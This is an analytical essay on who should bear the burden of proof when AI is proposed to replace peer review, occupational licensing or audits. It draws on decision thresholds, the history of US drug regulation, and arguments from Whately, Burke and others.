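# Who bears the burden of proof when AI replaces an established institution

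## What peer review, licensing and audits do, and what replacing them means

Peer review, occupational licensing and the independent audit are gatekeeping institutions, established arrangements for deciding who or what may pass. Peer review determines which research a journal or conference publishes, licensing determines who may practise an occupation, and an audit determines whether outsiders can rely on a company's accounts. AI systems now do parts of this work, and some people propose to let them do all of it. The evidence on such a proposal will seldom be conclusive, so the decision will often depend on the burden of proof, the rule that fixes which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. The burden could fall on the AI's backers to show that it is good enough, or on the defenders of the incumbent (the gatekeeping institution now in place) to show that it is worth keeping.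 Choosing between these requires knowing everything the incumbent does, including functions its name does not suggest.

### How the three institutions work

In peer review, an editor or a conference committee sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who read it, write reports and usually recommend accepting it, rejecting it or asking for changes. The editor or committee then decides. Publishers, learned societies and conference organisers run the process but rarely pay the reviewers. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing as volunteers, as Verma writes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026). The supply of volunteers is under strain. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and its organisers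 tripled the programme committee to 28,000 people.

*Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), an economic model of journals, treats human review as a single queue. If reviewers can handle μ papers a month and M papers arrive, the expected time in review is T = 1/(μ − M). With a capacity of 100 papers a month, an increase in arrivals from 90 to 99 raises the expected time from about three days to a month. An AI screen that turned away 20 of those 99 papers before human review would cut it to about a day and a half. Real journals are slower and messier than this, but the steep rise in delays near capacity accounts for much of the appeal of automated help.

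A licence is a government agency's award that gives a person legal authority to work in an occupation, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. A certification comes from a non-governmental body and attests only to knowledge or skill. By the Bureau's count, 21.6% of employed Americans held a licence in 2025, including 71.3% of healthcare practitioners and technicians and 59.8% of people in legal occupations. Typically, an applicant completes the required training, passes an examination and pays a fee, and the licensing board can later investigate complaints and revoke the licence. The typical American medical board consists of volunteer physicians and members of the public, and the state governor appoints most of them, according to the boards' federation, the FSMB. Physicians' licensing and registration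 fees fund the boards. Customers may also pay higher prices if licensing keeps competitors out.

In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud large enough to matter to someone relying on them. US law has required these audits of companies on the stock exchanges for more than 90 years (PCAOB, *Investor Bulletin*, 2025). Congress created the PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to set standards for the audits, inspect the firms and discipline them. An audit provides less assurance than many investors may suppose. Under *AS 3101*, the PCAOB's standard for the audit report, the auditor seeks "reasonable assurance" and examines evidence "on a test basis", which in practice means samples.

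A company pays for its own audit, although in the United States a committee of its board, not its chief executive, must choose the auditor. Lee and Crenshaw, two members of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, discussed this arrangement in *Who Watches the Watchers?*, their 2020 dissent against looser independence rules. They quoted the legal scholar Lynn Stout, who said that when the watched choose their watchdog, "they're not going to choose the toughest animal around."

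### Five jobs under one name

*A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) lists three functions of peer review: verifying claims, deciding what is good enough for the venue, and helping authors improve. The first two are forms of *filtering*, which keeps out bad work or unfit practitioners. The third is *improving* what passes. Referees improve papers through their comments, and auditors improve accounts when they find errors that the company corrects before publication. Licensing does little to improve practitioners once they have passed the examination.

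Licensing and audits do three further jobs. They give outsiders who cannot judge the work themselves a certification to rely on. They deter misconduct, because a surgeon could lose a licence and a finance director expects an audit. They also identify someone who answers for errors. An audit firm, for example, signs its report, and the PCAOB can discipline the firm. Peer review is weak on the last two jobs, because referees generally take the data on trust and most are anonymous.

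An AI may do one of these jobs well and another badly or not at all. Wang, Li and colleagues' survey *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which AI comments led more authors to revise their manuscripts. It also reports another in which automated reviewers gave papers much the same scores after experimenters had broken the link between evidence and claims. The first result is about improving papers and the second is about filtering them, and neither is much evidence of how well AI does the other job.

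Filtering papers can be divided into routine checks and expert judgement. *Certification under Cheap Generation* assumes, but does not show, that AI tools catch technical flaws and people judge whether a paper matters. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) similarly separates the part of evaluation that can be written down as rules, which is easy to scale, from expert judgement, which is not. In its model, experts review only a fraction of submissions, for example one in four. The same paper cites an argument by Fourie that a journal's approval keeps its value only if the journal commits to rejecting whatever it cannot read. Screening by rules may therefore let a journal process far more papers but make its approval less valuable for every one of them.

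Certification also depends on what outsiders believe. In a 2000 rule on auditors, the SEC said that investors who doubt an auditor's independence will draw little confidence from its opinion. A highly accurate AI could therefore filter well but certify poorly, because nobody trusts it yet. The opposite case, in which people keep trusting a certification that now involves less checking, seems more dangerous.

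Replacing human referees with AI can weaken deterrence. A human referee reads a paper once, and the author cannot test the wording on that referee first. An author who can query the AI reviewer, or a similar one, can adjust the wording until the score rises. Wang and colleagues describe this as an optimisation problem that the reviewing system creates for the people it is supposed to check. In audits, automation can strengthen deterrence, because software that examines every transaction is more likely to catch fraud that sampling would miss.

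In 2026 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, ran a team of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy) alongside its ordinary audit of a British listed company. Cath Burnet, the firm's UK head of audit, said that AI lets auditors test the complete data where they used to test a sample (Ingham, 2026, *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans*). She also said that she did not think AI would ever run an audit, because reaching a conclusion takes human judgement. Her firm sells human assurance, so her second opinion deserves some caution, but it matches the position of the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). Under the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, the firm and the partner in charge keep full responsibility for the quality of the audit, whatever tools they use.

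Reviewers of scientific papers have a similar instinct. *Beyond Detection* (2026) reports interviews with 14 people about AI in peer review. Thirteen of them distinguished supporting tasks, such as polishing a report or checking references, from the judgement itself, and held that a reviewer must be able to explain a judgement and take responsibility for it. Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common this view is, but the reasoning is easy to follow, since no board can strike an AI off a register. A company or a hospital could agree to answer for the AI's errors, but that takes a contract or a law, however good the model becomes.

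*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that peer review is one of the ways scientists collectively steer their field, so delegating it fully to AI would move that influence elsewhere, even if the AI resisted gaming and preserved a diversity of views. This argument has real force when reviewers judge which research matters, but very little when they check whether a reference exists.

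### Assistance, substitution and abolition

An AI gives *assistance* when it informs a human who still judges the paper, the patient or the accounts. *Substitution* occurs when the AI's output takes effect without a human making that judgement first, regardless of whose name appears on the letter.

Suppose a journal introduces an AI reviewer in stages. In the first year the AI writes comments, which the editor receives along with the referees' reports. This is plainly assistance. In the second year it adds a score from one to ten. This is still assistance because the editor also reads the paper, although a score probably sways a tired editor more than written comments do. Then submissions double, and the editor starts rejecting papers that score below four without opening them. For those papers this is substitution, even though nobody announced a change, the software is the same as it was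 the month before, and a human still signs every rejection. Papers that score four or more still get a human judgement, so the journal is running both systems at once. In the third year the AI accepts and rejects papers on its own, and substitution is complete. A right of appeal to the editor would soften this, but it would still be substitution, because the rejection takes effect first and an author who does not appeal never gets a human judgement.

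Wang and colleagues divide AI reviewing into much the same levels, from private feedback to authors, to help for reviewers, to an official AI review, and finally to scoring and the decision. They warn that capability at one level does not automatically justify use at the next. As the example shows, a journal can also move up a level unintentionally because its editor has run out of time.

Having "a human in the loop" does not establish whether an AI is assisting that person or replacing them. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) defines the term as a human who directs, authorises or reviews the system's actions or outputs while it runs. With agents, that person may set the initial goal and check the work only at certain control points. This definition suits auditing, where a partner is responsible for the whole engagement. At a journal, it could cover an editor who sets the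 cut-off score for rejection and occasionally looks over a batch of rejections, even though only software has assessed most of the rejected papers. An editor who opens each file for ten seconds and clicks "agree" is a harder case. Formally, the AI is assisting that editor, but whether it is in practice depends on how long the editor spends on each paper and how often the editor overrules the AI.

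*Abolition* means removing a check without replacing it, as when a state stops licensing an occupation. The Minneapolis Fed's *What new data tell us about the growth of occupational licensure* calls this "quite rare". After abolition, customers can at least find out that nobody has vetted the person they are hiring, and they can look for other signs of quality. After substitution, they still see a certificate, even if the new check is poor. A poor substitute may catch some errors that abolition would let through, but it can also go wrong for longer before anyone notices.

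Replacing an institution can also abolish some of its functions. If the journal's AI returns only "accept" or "reject", it filters papers as peer review did but does nothing to improve them, and a trial that measured only the accuracy of its decisions would not detect that loss.

### How far AI has come, and who is involved

By late 2026 AI was common in peer review, mostly as an assistant. Verma cites a survey in which more than half of researchers reported using AI tools while reviewing. At AAAI's 2026 conference, all 22,977 papers that entered full review received an AI report, without a score or recommendation, alongside the human reviews. Uses in licensed work have been narrower, and include a pilot in Utah in which an AI system renews certain prescriptions. In audits, according to the FRC, current and potential uses range from matching documents to samples and summarising minutes to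 agents that automate certain procedures. Umesh (2026) reports in *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* that KPMG went further, using more than 100 agents across every phase of an audit. An auditor had to step in when one agent failed to match regulations with the company's documents, and the firm plans up to 20 more trials on larger audits. The agents did not replace the auditors, since staff set the agents' tasks, checked their work and signed off the results, as Kobie reports in *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* (2026). The favourable verdict on the trial is KPMG's own.

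The people who propose an AI usually have a backlog to clear or a product to sell. Some are insiders. Publishers, editors and conference chairs have called for automation in peer review, and KPMG's own partners and staff built its system. Referees, licensed professionals and auditors know better than anyone where the existing check fails, but they also stand to lose from its replacement. Doctors and auditors could lose income, while unpaid referees would mainly lose their say in what counts as good work. Many referees would welcome the lighter workload.

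Readers, patients and investors depend on peer review, licensing and audits because they cannot assess the work themselves. For the same reason, they are badly placed to judge a replacement. They are also mostly absent when others discuss the future of these checks.

Who decides whether AI can replace human judgment depends on the institution. A conference committee can change its reviewing rules for next year on its own authority. Letting software do what the law reserves for a licensed professional generally requires action by a legislature or a regulator. An audit firm may choose its tools but must satisfy the standards of a body such as the PCAOB or the FRC. Some of these decision-makers have a stake in the outcome. Conference organisers both propose the AI and rule on the proposal, and physicians hold many of the seats on the boards that regulate physicians. Lee and Crenshaw object to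 auditors assessing their own independence because people are often inept at perceiving their own conflicts of interest, and that objection applies to both groups.

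## What a burden of proof decides

Most of the vocabulary of proof comes from courts, which have always had to rule for one side even when the evidence is inconclusive. In law, "burden of proof" covers two duties that are easy to confuse.

The *burden of production* is the duty to bring some evidence. A party that has this burden and brings too little evidence loses by default, however weak the other side's case. The *burden of persuasion* matters once there is evidence to weigh, and the party that has it loses if the decision-maker remains unconvinced. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow notes in *Burden of Proof* (2012), an article on how strong evidence should be before a court or agency acts on it, that "burden of proof" on its own now tends to mean the burden of persuasion.

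*USV Pharmaceutical v. Weinberger*, a 1973 U.S. Supreme Court case, involved a company that failed to meet its burden of production, the duty to submit enough evidence. The company sold drugs containing a citrus extract and went to court to argue that they were exempt from a rule requiring proof of effectiveness. Meanwhile, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) continued its own proceedings. The company submitted no well-controlled studies, and the FDA withdrew its approval of the drugs without first having to prove that they were ineffective.

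The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be for the side with the burden to win. American civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The standard is chosen separately from who has the burden, but each choice affects how much the other matters. Suppose the evidence leaves a conference committee 60% confident that an AI reviewer is at least as good as its referees. Under a more-likely-than-not standard, the committee adopts the AI whether its backers have to prove that it is as good or the referees' defenders have to prove that it is worse. Under a 90% standard, whichever side has the burden loses. The burden therefore decides only exact ties under the more-likely-than-not standard, but under the 90% standard it decides every case in which the committee's confidence is between 10% and 90%.

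### Presumption and probability

A *presumption* is what a decision-maker takes as true until someone brings enough evidence against it. The classic account outside the law is in *Elements of Rhetoric* by Richard Whately, an Anglican archbishop (Whately, 1836). He described a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground", meaning that a presumed claim stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it. He denied that this makes the claim probable. A court presumes a prisoner innocent without supposing that most prisoners are, and the law leaves a man in possession of his land without first deciding that he is probably its rightful owner.

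Whately held that there is a presumption in favour of every existing institution. He allowed that most institutions could probably be improved, but change is not good in itself, so whoever wants one should show cause. He added that the challenger should show both a present inconvenience and the possibility of something better. By that test, even a long list of peer review's failings does not make the case for an AI reviewer. The burden covers only what the challenger wants to change. Whately wrote that the Protestant reformers had to justify each change they made, but not the practices they kept. Someone who proposes that software check references, while referees do everything else as before, would have to prove only that the software can check references.

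He also described an opposite presumption, that every restriction is in itself an evil, so its defenders should have to show that it is necessary. The two presumptions conflict over professional licensing, which is both an existing institution and a restriction. A medical board can say that it was there first, and the maker of an AI prescriber can reply that the board is stopping people from getting treatment. The conflict is milder for a journal, because an author can send a rejected paper to another one.

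Whately offered little help in choosing between such claims. Godden and Walton observe in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (2007) that he left it to common sense to identify presumptions and judge which of two is stronger, and never properly explained what justifies them. He even paired his presumption in favour of experts with a counter-presumption that experts favour whatever makes them look superior to laypeople. Godden and Walton also recount the Victorian logician Alfred Sidgwick's objection that rules about presumption need an authority to frame them, and ordinary argument has none. Two people arguing about AI in a newspaper cannot impose such a rule on each other. A conference committee or a legislature can adopt one, but it still needs a reason for its choice.

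### Deriving the threshold

One reason could come from the harm a wrong decision does. An AI is *adequate* if it is at least as good as the incumbent. A *false admission* accepts an inadequate AI, and a *false refusal* rejects an adequate one. Let H be the loss from a false admission and L the loss from a false refusal, each measured against the right decision in the same circumstances. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the AI is adequate.

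If the committee admits the AI, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p)H. If it refuses, the expected loss is pL. Admission is the better choice when

(1 − p)H < pL, that is, when p > H/(H + L).

With H = 90 and L = 10, the threshold is 90/100, or 0.9. A committee that is 80% sure the AI is adequate should refuse it, because admitting it has an expected loss of 0.2 × 90 = 18, while refusing it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8. With equal losses, the threshold is 0.5. With H = 10 and L = 90, the threshold is 0.1, and the incumbent's defenders would have to make the committee at least 90% sure that the AI is inadequate.

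This is a simple form of the comparison Kaplow makes for what he calls the regulation of future conduct, meaning decisions such as granting a licence or approving a drug, which permit or prohibit something from now on. Punishing past conduct is a different problem, since the prospect of punishment changes what people do beforehand. An examiner, he writes, should be much surer of a driver who will carry hazardous substances than of an ordinary motorist. A drug agency may reasonably approve a medicine that helps fewer than half of the patients who take it, if it helps them dramatically and its side effects are mild. He is sceptical of the civil courts' 50% rule. It minimises the number of errors, which is the right aim only if both kinds of error are equally harmful, and judges and scholars mostly assume that they are.

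High stakes do not by themselves justify a high threshold. As Kaplow points out for criminal trials, multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same factor does not change the balance between them. H = 900 and L = 100 give the same threshold of 0.9 as before. Those who argue that medicine is too important to accept less than near-certainty must therefore also assume that a bad AI would do much more damage than the lack of a good one. Stronger versions of the precautionary principle come close to assuming this.

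The threshold can also differ between two places considering the same software. A journal with a short queue loses little by refusing a good AI reviewer. L could be several times larger at a journal close to the limit of its referees' capacity, where a few more submissions add weeks of delay. If L rises from 10 to 90 while H stays at 90, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The two editors could therefore agree on every number in the same trial and rightly reach opposite decisions.

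Many disputes about the burden of proof are probably of this kind. Imagine two committee members who both put p at 0.8. One thinks H is 90 and L is 10, and insists that the AI's backers have not proved their case. The other thinks H is only 30, which gives a threshold of 0.75, and complains that the committee is demanding the impossible. They agree about the evidence and how to reason from it, but disagree about how much harm a bad AI reviewer would do, and they could make more progress by discussing that.

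Other disputes are about p, especially its starting value. Suppose that an adequate AI would pass a certain trial 90% of the time and an inadequate one 20% of the time. If a committee starts with p at 0.5, a pass raises it to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. If it starts with p at 0.7, the same pass raises it to about 0.91, which is above a threshold of 0.9. Kaplow stresses that starting probabilities matter a great deal in decisions about future conduct, and compares ignoring them to interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is. A presumption can also affect the decision twice if a committee starts with a low p because it feels that the incumbent deserves the benefit of the doubt, and then sets a high threshold for the same reason. Under Whately's distinction, the fact that peer review was there first may be a reason for caution, but it is hardly evidence that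 a particular AI is worse.

### Whether burdens add anything

If one number determines both who has the burden of proof and how heavy it is, the idea of a burden seems redundant, because we could estimate p, H and L and act on the estimates. Kaplow comes close to this view. In his analysis of future conduct, the default doesn't matter, and prohibition is the rule for ties only because some rule is needed.

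The objection seems right to me for a decision on evidence that already exists, except that a person would still have to supply the three numbers. But Kaplow acknowledges that he reaches his result by leaving out the cost of applying for permission, and the formula likewise takes the evidence as given. Somebody has to produce that evidence, and who bears the burden affects who will do so and therefore what evidence is available for estimating p.

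The committee that refused at p = 0.8 had an expected loss of 8. A trial that revealed for certain whether the AI was adequate would eliminate that loss, so it would be worth running if its cost, plus any loss from waiting for the result, came to no more than 8. Whether anyone would run it depends on who has to pay. If the backers do, a company expecting large sales will probably run the trial, while a university group giving its software away may not be able to. Kaplow notes that when applying is costly, only applicants with enough to gain will come forward. If the burden is on the defenders, unpaid referees would have to finance a trial of AI reviewing. They are very unlikely to do so, and the AI would be adopted by default.

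Hay and Spier (1997) argue that the burden of proof in civil litigation can, if used well, minimise what the parties spend on gathering evidence. On that reasoning, it should often fall on the side that can get the evidence more cheaply, which depends on who already holds it. A developer knows which tests its system failed and which it never ran. But a journal has its referees' reports, and a hospital has the records of its doctors' mistakes, and without these nobody can tell whether the AI is better or worse than what it would replace. If the backers had to prove superiority and the incumbent could keep its records closed, the backers might lose even with a good product. A sensible rule could leave the burden of persuasion on the backers while requiring the incumbent to produce its error rates.

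The formula also doesn't account for who bears the losses. It adds them up, so 10 units of harm to patients who cannot get a doctor count the same as 10 units to a clinic's owners. It also has no term for time, although false refusals and false admissions both do more harm the longer they last. People may discover a false admission from the record of the AI in use, if somebody is looking. A false refusal prevents that record from being created, so it could go on indefinitely without anyone learning that it was false.

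### Who had to show what in US drug law

In American drug law, these elements changed one at a time. Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, manufacturers could sell a medicine without first submitting anything to the government, though it had to meet standards of strength and purity. To get it off the market, the government had to show that its label was false and misleading (Meadows, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, 2006). After officials seized a worthless cancer treatment in 1910, the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover false claims about a medicine's effectiveness.

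In 1912 Congress banned false claims about a medicine's effects, but only if the seller intended fraud. The government still bore the burden of proof, and now had to prove what the seller knew. In one case, a former shirt salesman sold a horsetail weed extract called Banbar as a remedy for diabetes. Prosecutors presented the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury found for the salesman. Evidence that a product was useless did little to prove that its seller intended fraud.

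In 1937 a Tennessee company sold sulfanilamide, a new antibacterial drug, dissolved in a solvent chemically close to antifreeze. The company had not tested the mixture, and the law did not require it to. Meadows reports that 107 people died, many of them children; *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* reports 105 deaths. Better estimates of H and L would not have helped a regulator much, because nobody had produced the evidence for p.

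The law that followed, the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), shifted the burden of proof on safety to the manufacturer. According to *Part II* of the FDA's history of itself, a manufacturer now had to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The manufacturer still didn't have to prove in advance that the drug was effective. The government could go to court over a false therapeutic claim once the drug was on sale, and it no longer had to prove fraud, although Congress set a heavier penalty for offenders who intended to defraud or mislead.

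Meadows writes that approval was automatic if the FDA did not act on an application within a set period. The manufacturer had the burden of proving safety, but won if the agency ran out of time. This could have mattered a good deal, since the agency received more than 6,000 applications in the first nine years and 13,000 by 1962, according to the FDA's *Part III*.

Thalidomide brought the next change. This sedative caused severe malformations in thousands of babies abroad, but Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market. The safety disaster led to a law about effectiveness because, by Meadows's account, Senator Estes Kefauver had already held hearings on the poor evidence behind many drugs, and thalidomide gave Congress the opportunity to act on those hearings.

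Under the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, the manufacturer had to show that a drug was both safe and effective, and the government had to refuse the drug if either showing was missing. On safety, it had to refuse if the tests showed the drug to be unsafe, if they "do not show that such drug is safe", or if there was too little information to tell. The law thus explicitly counted a lack of information against the applicant. On effectiveness, the manufacturer needed "substantial evidence", which Congress defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug would do what its label claimed. This standard is stricter about the kind of study than about certainty, since it requires only that experts *could* reach that conclusion.

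Congress also ended automatic approval. The FDA had 180 days either to approve an application or to offer the applicant a hearing, but the drug stayed off the market until it was approved. To withdraw an approval on safety grounds, the government needed new evidence, such as further clinical experience or results from a better test. Evidence that left the drug "not shown to be safe" was enough, even if it did not prove the drug dangerous. If there was an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary in charge could suspend approval first and hold the hearing afterwards.

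Older drugs got easier treatment in both 1938 and 1962, much as Whately would have expected. The 1938 Act did not count a drug as "new" if it had been subject to the 1906 law and its label still made the same claims about how to use it. In 1962 Congress exempted certain drugs already on sale from the new effectiveness rule, so long as their labelled uses stayed the same. Two similar drugs could face opposite burdens of proof because one had gone on sale earlier. Long use is some evidence that a drug is safe, though Banbar had also been on sale before the 1938 Act.

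Later reforms dealt with payment and delay, which the formula leaves out. From 1992, Meadows writes, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide sooner without changing the standard. A 1987 regulation had already let patients with life-threatening diseases and no alternative treatment take promising drugs that were still being tested. In 1992 the agency also formalised a faster route to approval. It could approve a drug on evidence such as tumour shrinkage, before anyone knew whether patients lived longer, and the manufacturer then had to verify the benefit while the drug was on sale.

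## The argument that an institution keeps its place until the AI is proven

Whately defended a presumption in favour of existing institutions without claiming that they are probably good. A more ambitious argument treats an institution's survival as evidence in its favour, and concludes that anyone who wants an AI to replace it must prove the case. The argument has four premises:

1. Long-lasting institutions serve functions that nobody has fully listed.
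2. Tests of an AI measure only the listed functions.
3. People notice the loss of an unlisted function late, and repairing it is costly.
4. The proposer profits from adoption and holds the evidence about the AI.

Therefore the proposer must prove that the AI is good enough, and the institution stays until then.

Each premise affects either the threshold in p > H/(H + L) or the evidence for meeting it. If institutions have functions that no test covers, a good test result should raise p, the probability that the AI is adequate, by less than it would seem to. If losses appear late and are severe, H, the harm from admitting a bad AI, is larger. And if the proposer has a stake in the result and controls the data, a committee should give that data less weight.

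### Functions nobody has listed

Edmund Burke, an Irish-born British politician, made the classic case in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He thought one person's stock of reason was small compared with what a society accumulates over generations. He wrote that states often contain "obscure and almost latent causes" that seem unimportant at first, though much of a state's prosperity or adversity may depend on them. He therefore urged "infinite caution" before anyone pulled down a structure that had served society tolerably well for ages. He also held that a state must be able to change in order to preserve itself.

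The best-known illustration of this idea comes from *The Thing* (1929) by the English essayist G. K. Chesterton, in a passage quoted in *Chesterton's fence*. A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer tells him to go away and think. If he comes back able to say what the fence is for, the wiser reformer may let him destroy it.

Chesterton asks less of a reformer than Burke does. The reformer has to explain what the fence is for, which is closer to a burden of production than to a burden of persuasion. An editor who wanted to replace referees with an AI would have to describe everything referees do, but would not have to prove that the AI does all of it equally well. Chesterton also assumed that somebody had a reason for putting up the fence. Burke's latent causes may never have been anybody's purpose, so studying the founders' intentions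 might not uncover them.

One such cause, the difficulty of writing, came to light recently. According to *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, institutions had relied on this difficulty to limit how much they received. Once AI made writing easy, generated text flooded journals, courts and newspapers, and the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed its submissions for a time. Few journals would have recognized the difficulty of writing a paper as a safeguard, which supports Burke. But the example is awkward for anyone defending human referees, because the safeguard failed while they were still in place. It failed because authors had adopted AI, and keeping the referees will not restore it.

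Institutions also last because their members profit from them. Survival is evidence of usefulness only if useless institutions tend to disappear, and that requires competition. Journals compete to some extent, but a medical board does not, because the law punishes people who practise without its licence. Such a board could last a century even if it did nothing except keep fees high. Similarly, a listed company must buy an audit whether or not its investors find audits helpful. Peer review may be too recent for Burke's argument to apply, since the historian Melinda Baldwin has shown that *Nature* began requiring outside refereeing only in 1973.

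Unlisted effects can also be bad, as Burke himself allowed when he wrote of prosperity or adversity. Referees may hold back ideas that threaten their own work, which no journal lists as an effect of peer review. An AI could have unlisted benefits too. Ignorance about what an institution does counts in its favour only if there is some reason to expect the unknown effects to be helpful on balance. There is such a reason when the institution has had to compete and adapt, but much less of one when the law protects it from competition.

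### What a test leaves out

The economist Friedrich Hayek explained why so much goes unlisted. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy runs on exists only as "dispersed bits" in separate people's minds. Much of it concerns particular times and places. A shipper, for example, may know which steamers are about to sail half empty. Statistics could not convey all of this knowledge to a central planner.

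Editors have this kind of knowledge. An editor may know that one referee is harsh about everything and that another writes a long report only when something is wrong. Neither fact appears in a dataset of reports and decisions, so a trial that scores an AI against that dataset cannot show what happens once nobody has such knowledge.

A trial that compares only reports can also overlook what else refereeing produces. *The text is not the product* (Herzog, 2026) questions the common assumption that text is what academics produce. The same doubt could apply to refereeing, since a young scientist may learn to judge evidence by writing reports. If editors compared human and AI reports and preferred the AI's, they would learn nothing about that training.

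Hayek's argument does not easily support a licensing board, however. He thought competition put dispersed knowledge to use, and a board that sets one standard for a whole state looks more like the central planner he criticized than the shipper he praised. His argument could equally support letting clinics and patients try an AI and judge it for themselves.

The larger difficulty is that people can invoke unlisted functions to block any change. Suppose a trial leaves a committee 95% sure that an AI filters papers as well as referees do, but the committee also sees a one-in-four chance that the replacement would lose something important that the trial did not cover. If the two are independent, p is 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71, well below a threshold of 0.9. Even a perfect result on filtering could raise p only to 0.75. The backers could not meet their burden with any trial of filtering, and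 the one-in-four estimate that blocked them would be based only on the committee's unease.

A fair rule would require anyone who relies on an unlisted function to name it and say what observation would show that it had been lost. The next trial could then test for it. Burke might reply that nobody can name latent causes in advance. Some allowance for them is reasonable, but it should shrink with each year in which some journals use the AI without a failure of this kind, because a committee that never reduces the allowance is in effect refusing the AI.

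### Losses that come to light late

Burke warned that schemes with pleasing beginnings often have "shameful and lamentable conclusions". Refereeing could follow this pattern. Suppose a field hands all its reviewing to an AI this year. Decisions come faster and cost less, and a one-year trial would record only those gains. For perhaps a decade, senior scientists who learned to referee under the old system can still recognise a bad decision and complain about it. Once they retire, they leave successors who have never refereed a paper, and bringing back human review would mean training thousands of people with hardly anyone left to teach them. Some historical cases of removed checks followed a similar course. Other losses appear quickly, as when editors noticed the surge of AI-written submissions because it arrived in their inboxes.

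Keeping the institution also harms people, such as the patient who cannot get a prescription renewed and the doctoral student whose sound paper a careless referee rejects. These harms may be discovered even later, because a treatment that nobody gave leaves little trace. Late discovery therefore increases L, the harm from refusing a good AI, as well as H. If both rise in proportion, the threshold does not change.

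The argument justifies a higher standard of proof only if the damage from admitting a bad AI is harder to undo than the damage from refusing a good one. This is plausible when an AI would replace all of a journal's referees, because the journal could not produce a new generation of experienced referees in a year. If it refused the AI instead, it could adopt it the next year, although that would not help the authors it turned away in the meantime. The argument is very weak for software that only checks references, since few skills would be lost and an editor could switch the software off the same day.

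### Who profits and who holds the evidence

A company that sells an AI reviewer earns money from each adoption, and it alone knows how many trials it has run. In the previous section's example, an adequate AI passed a trial 90% of the time and an inadequate one 20% of the time, so a single pass raised p from 0.5 to about 0.82. Suppose the company runs five independent trials and publishes only one that the AI passed. An inadequate AI will pass at least one of the five with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and an adequate one is almost certain to. The published pass should raise p only to about 0.60. A committee that does not know about the other four trials will be far too confident in the AI.

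Giving the company the burden of proof encourages it to disclose its results. If the committee counts missing results against the AI, as missing information counted against a manufacturer under the 1962 drug law, a company with five good trials has a strong reason to show all five.

But an incumbent's defenders may also have incomes to protect and records that only they hold, and not every proposer has something to sell. The premise therefore supports disclosure by both sides. It supports favoring the incumbent when the evidence is evenly balanced only if the proposer can select its evidence more easily than the incumbent can. That is probably true of a software company competing with a hospital, because the company chooses which trials to run, while lawsuits and complaints expose some of the hospital's errors without its consent. The company would have a smaller advantage over a journal,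 which faces much less exposure of that kind.

### Hartzog and Silbey's version

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025, revised June 2026), by two law professors at Boston University, makes the strongest recent case for the incumbent institutions. It mainly covers law, universities, the press and civic life, but Hartzog and Silbey say that similar arguments apply to medicine and finance. They count peer review among the practices that make universities work. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as medicine, not an organisation such as a hospital. A successful trial in one hospital could therefore provide little evidence about the effect on medicine.

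They argue that AI's *affordances*, their term for the properties that invite some uses and discourage others, damage institutions in three ways.

The first is that AI erodes expertise. People practise their skills less and pass less on to their successors when AI gets things right, and somebody has to spend time finding and correcting its errors when it doesn't. As evidence that skills are lost, Hartzog and Silbey cite what they call a "nascent but growing" body of research, including a survey in which knowledge workers reported making less mental effort when they used AI. The survey gives a reason to worry about reliance on AI, but it does not measure a decline in skill over years. They also claim that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces original ideas. That claim has held up poorly, but the argument doesn't need it, since people would still get less practice if AI were always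 right.

AI also removes opportunities to challenge a decision. When a decision passes through several people, each can ask for reasons, object or propose a different rule. If an insurer's AI decides which medical bills to cover, a patient may learn only that the cost has gone up. The rule is now inside the software, chosen by people who know about coding rather than healthcare. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch, which turned out to be a system error. They argue that an AI has nothing at stake and no motive to defy its superiors. Petrov is a single, very favourable case, and it doesn't show how often people override a machine that is right. Still, peer review has a modest equivalent in the referee who defends an unfashionable paper against the rest of the panel.

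Finally, AI isolates people. Colleagues who deal with software instead of each other get less practice at disagreeing and feel less commitment to a common purpose. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey about "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. Of the workers who had received some, 54% thought the sender less creative and 42% less trustworthy. These figures are about colleagues who carelessly used AI to assist their work, so they do not show what happens when AI takes over a decision. Isolation also seems the weakest of the three arguments when applied to peer review, because most referees are anonymous and never meet the author.

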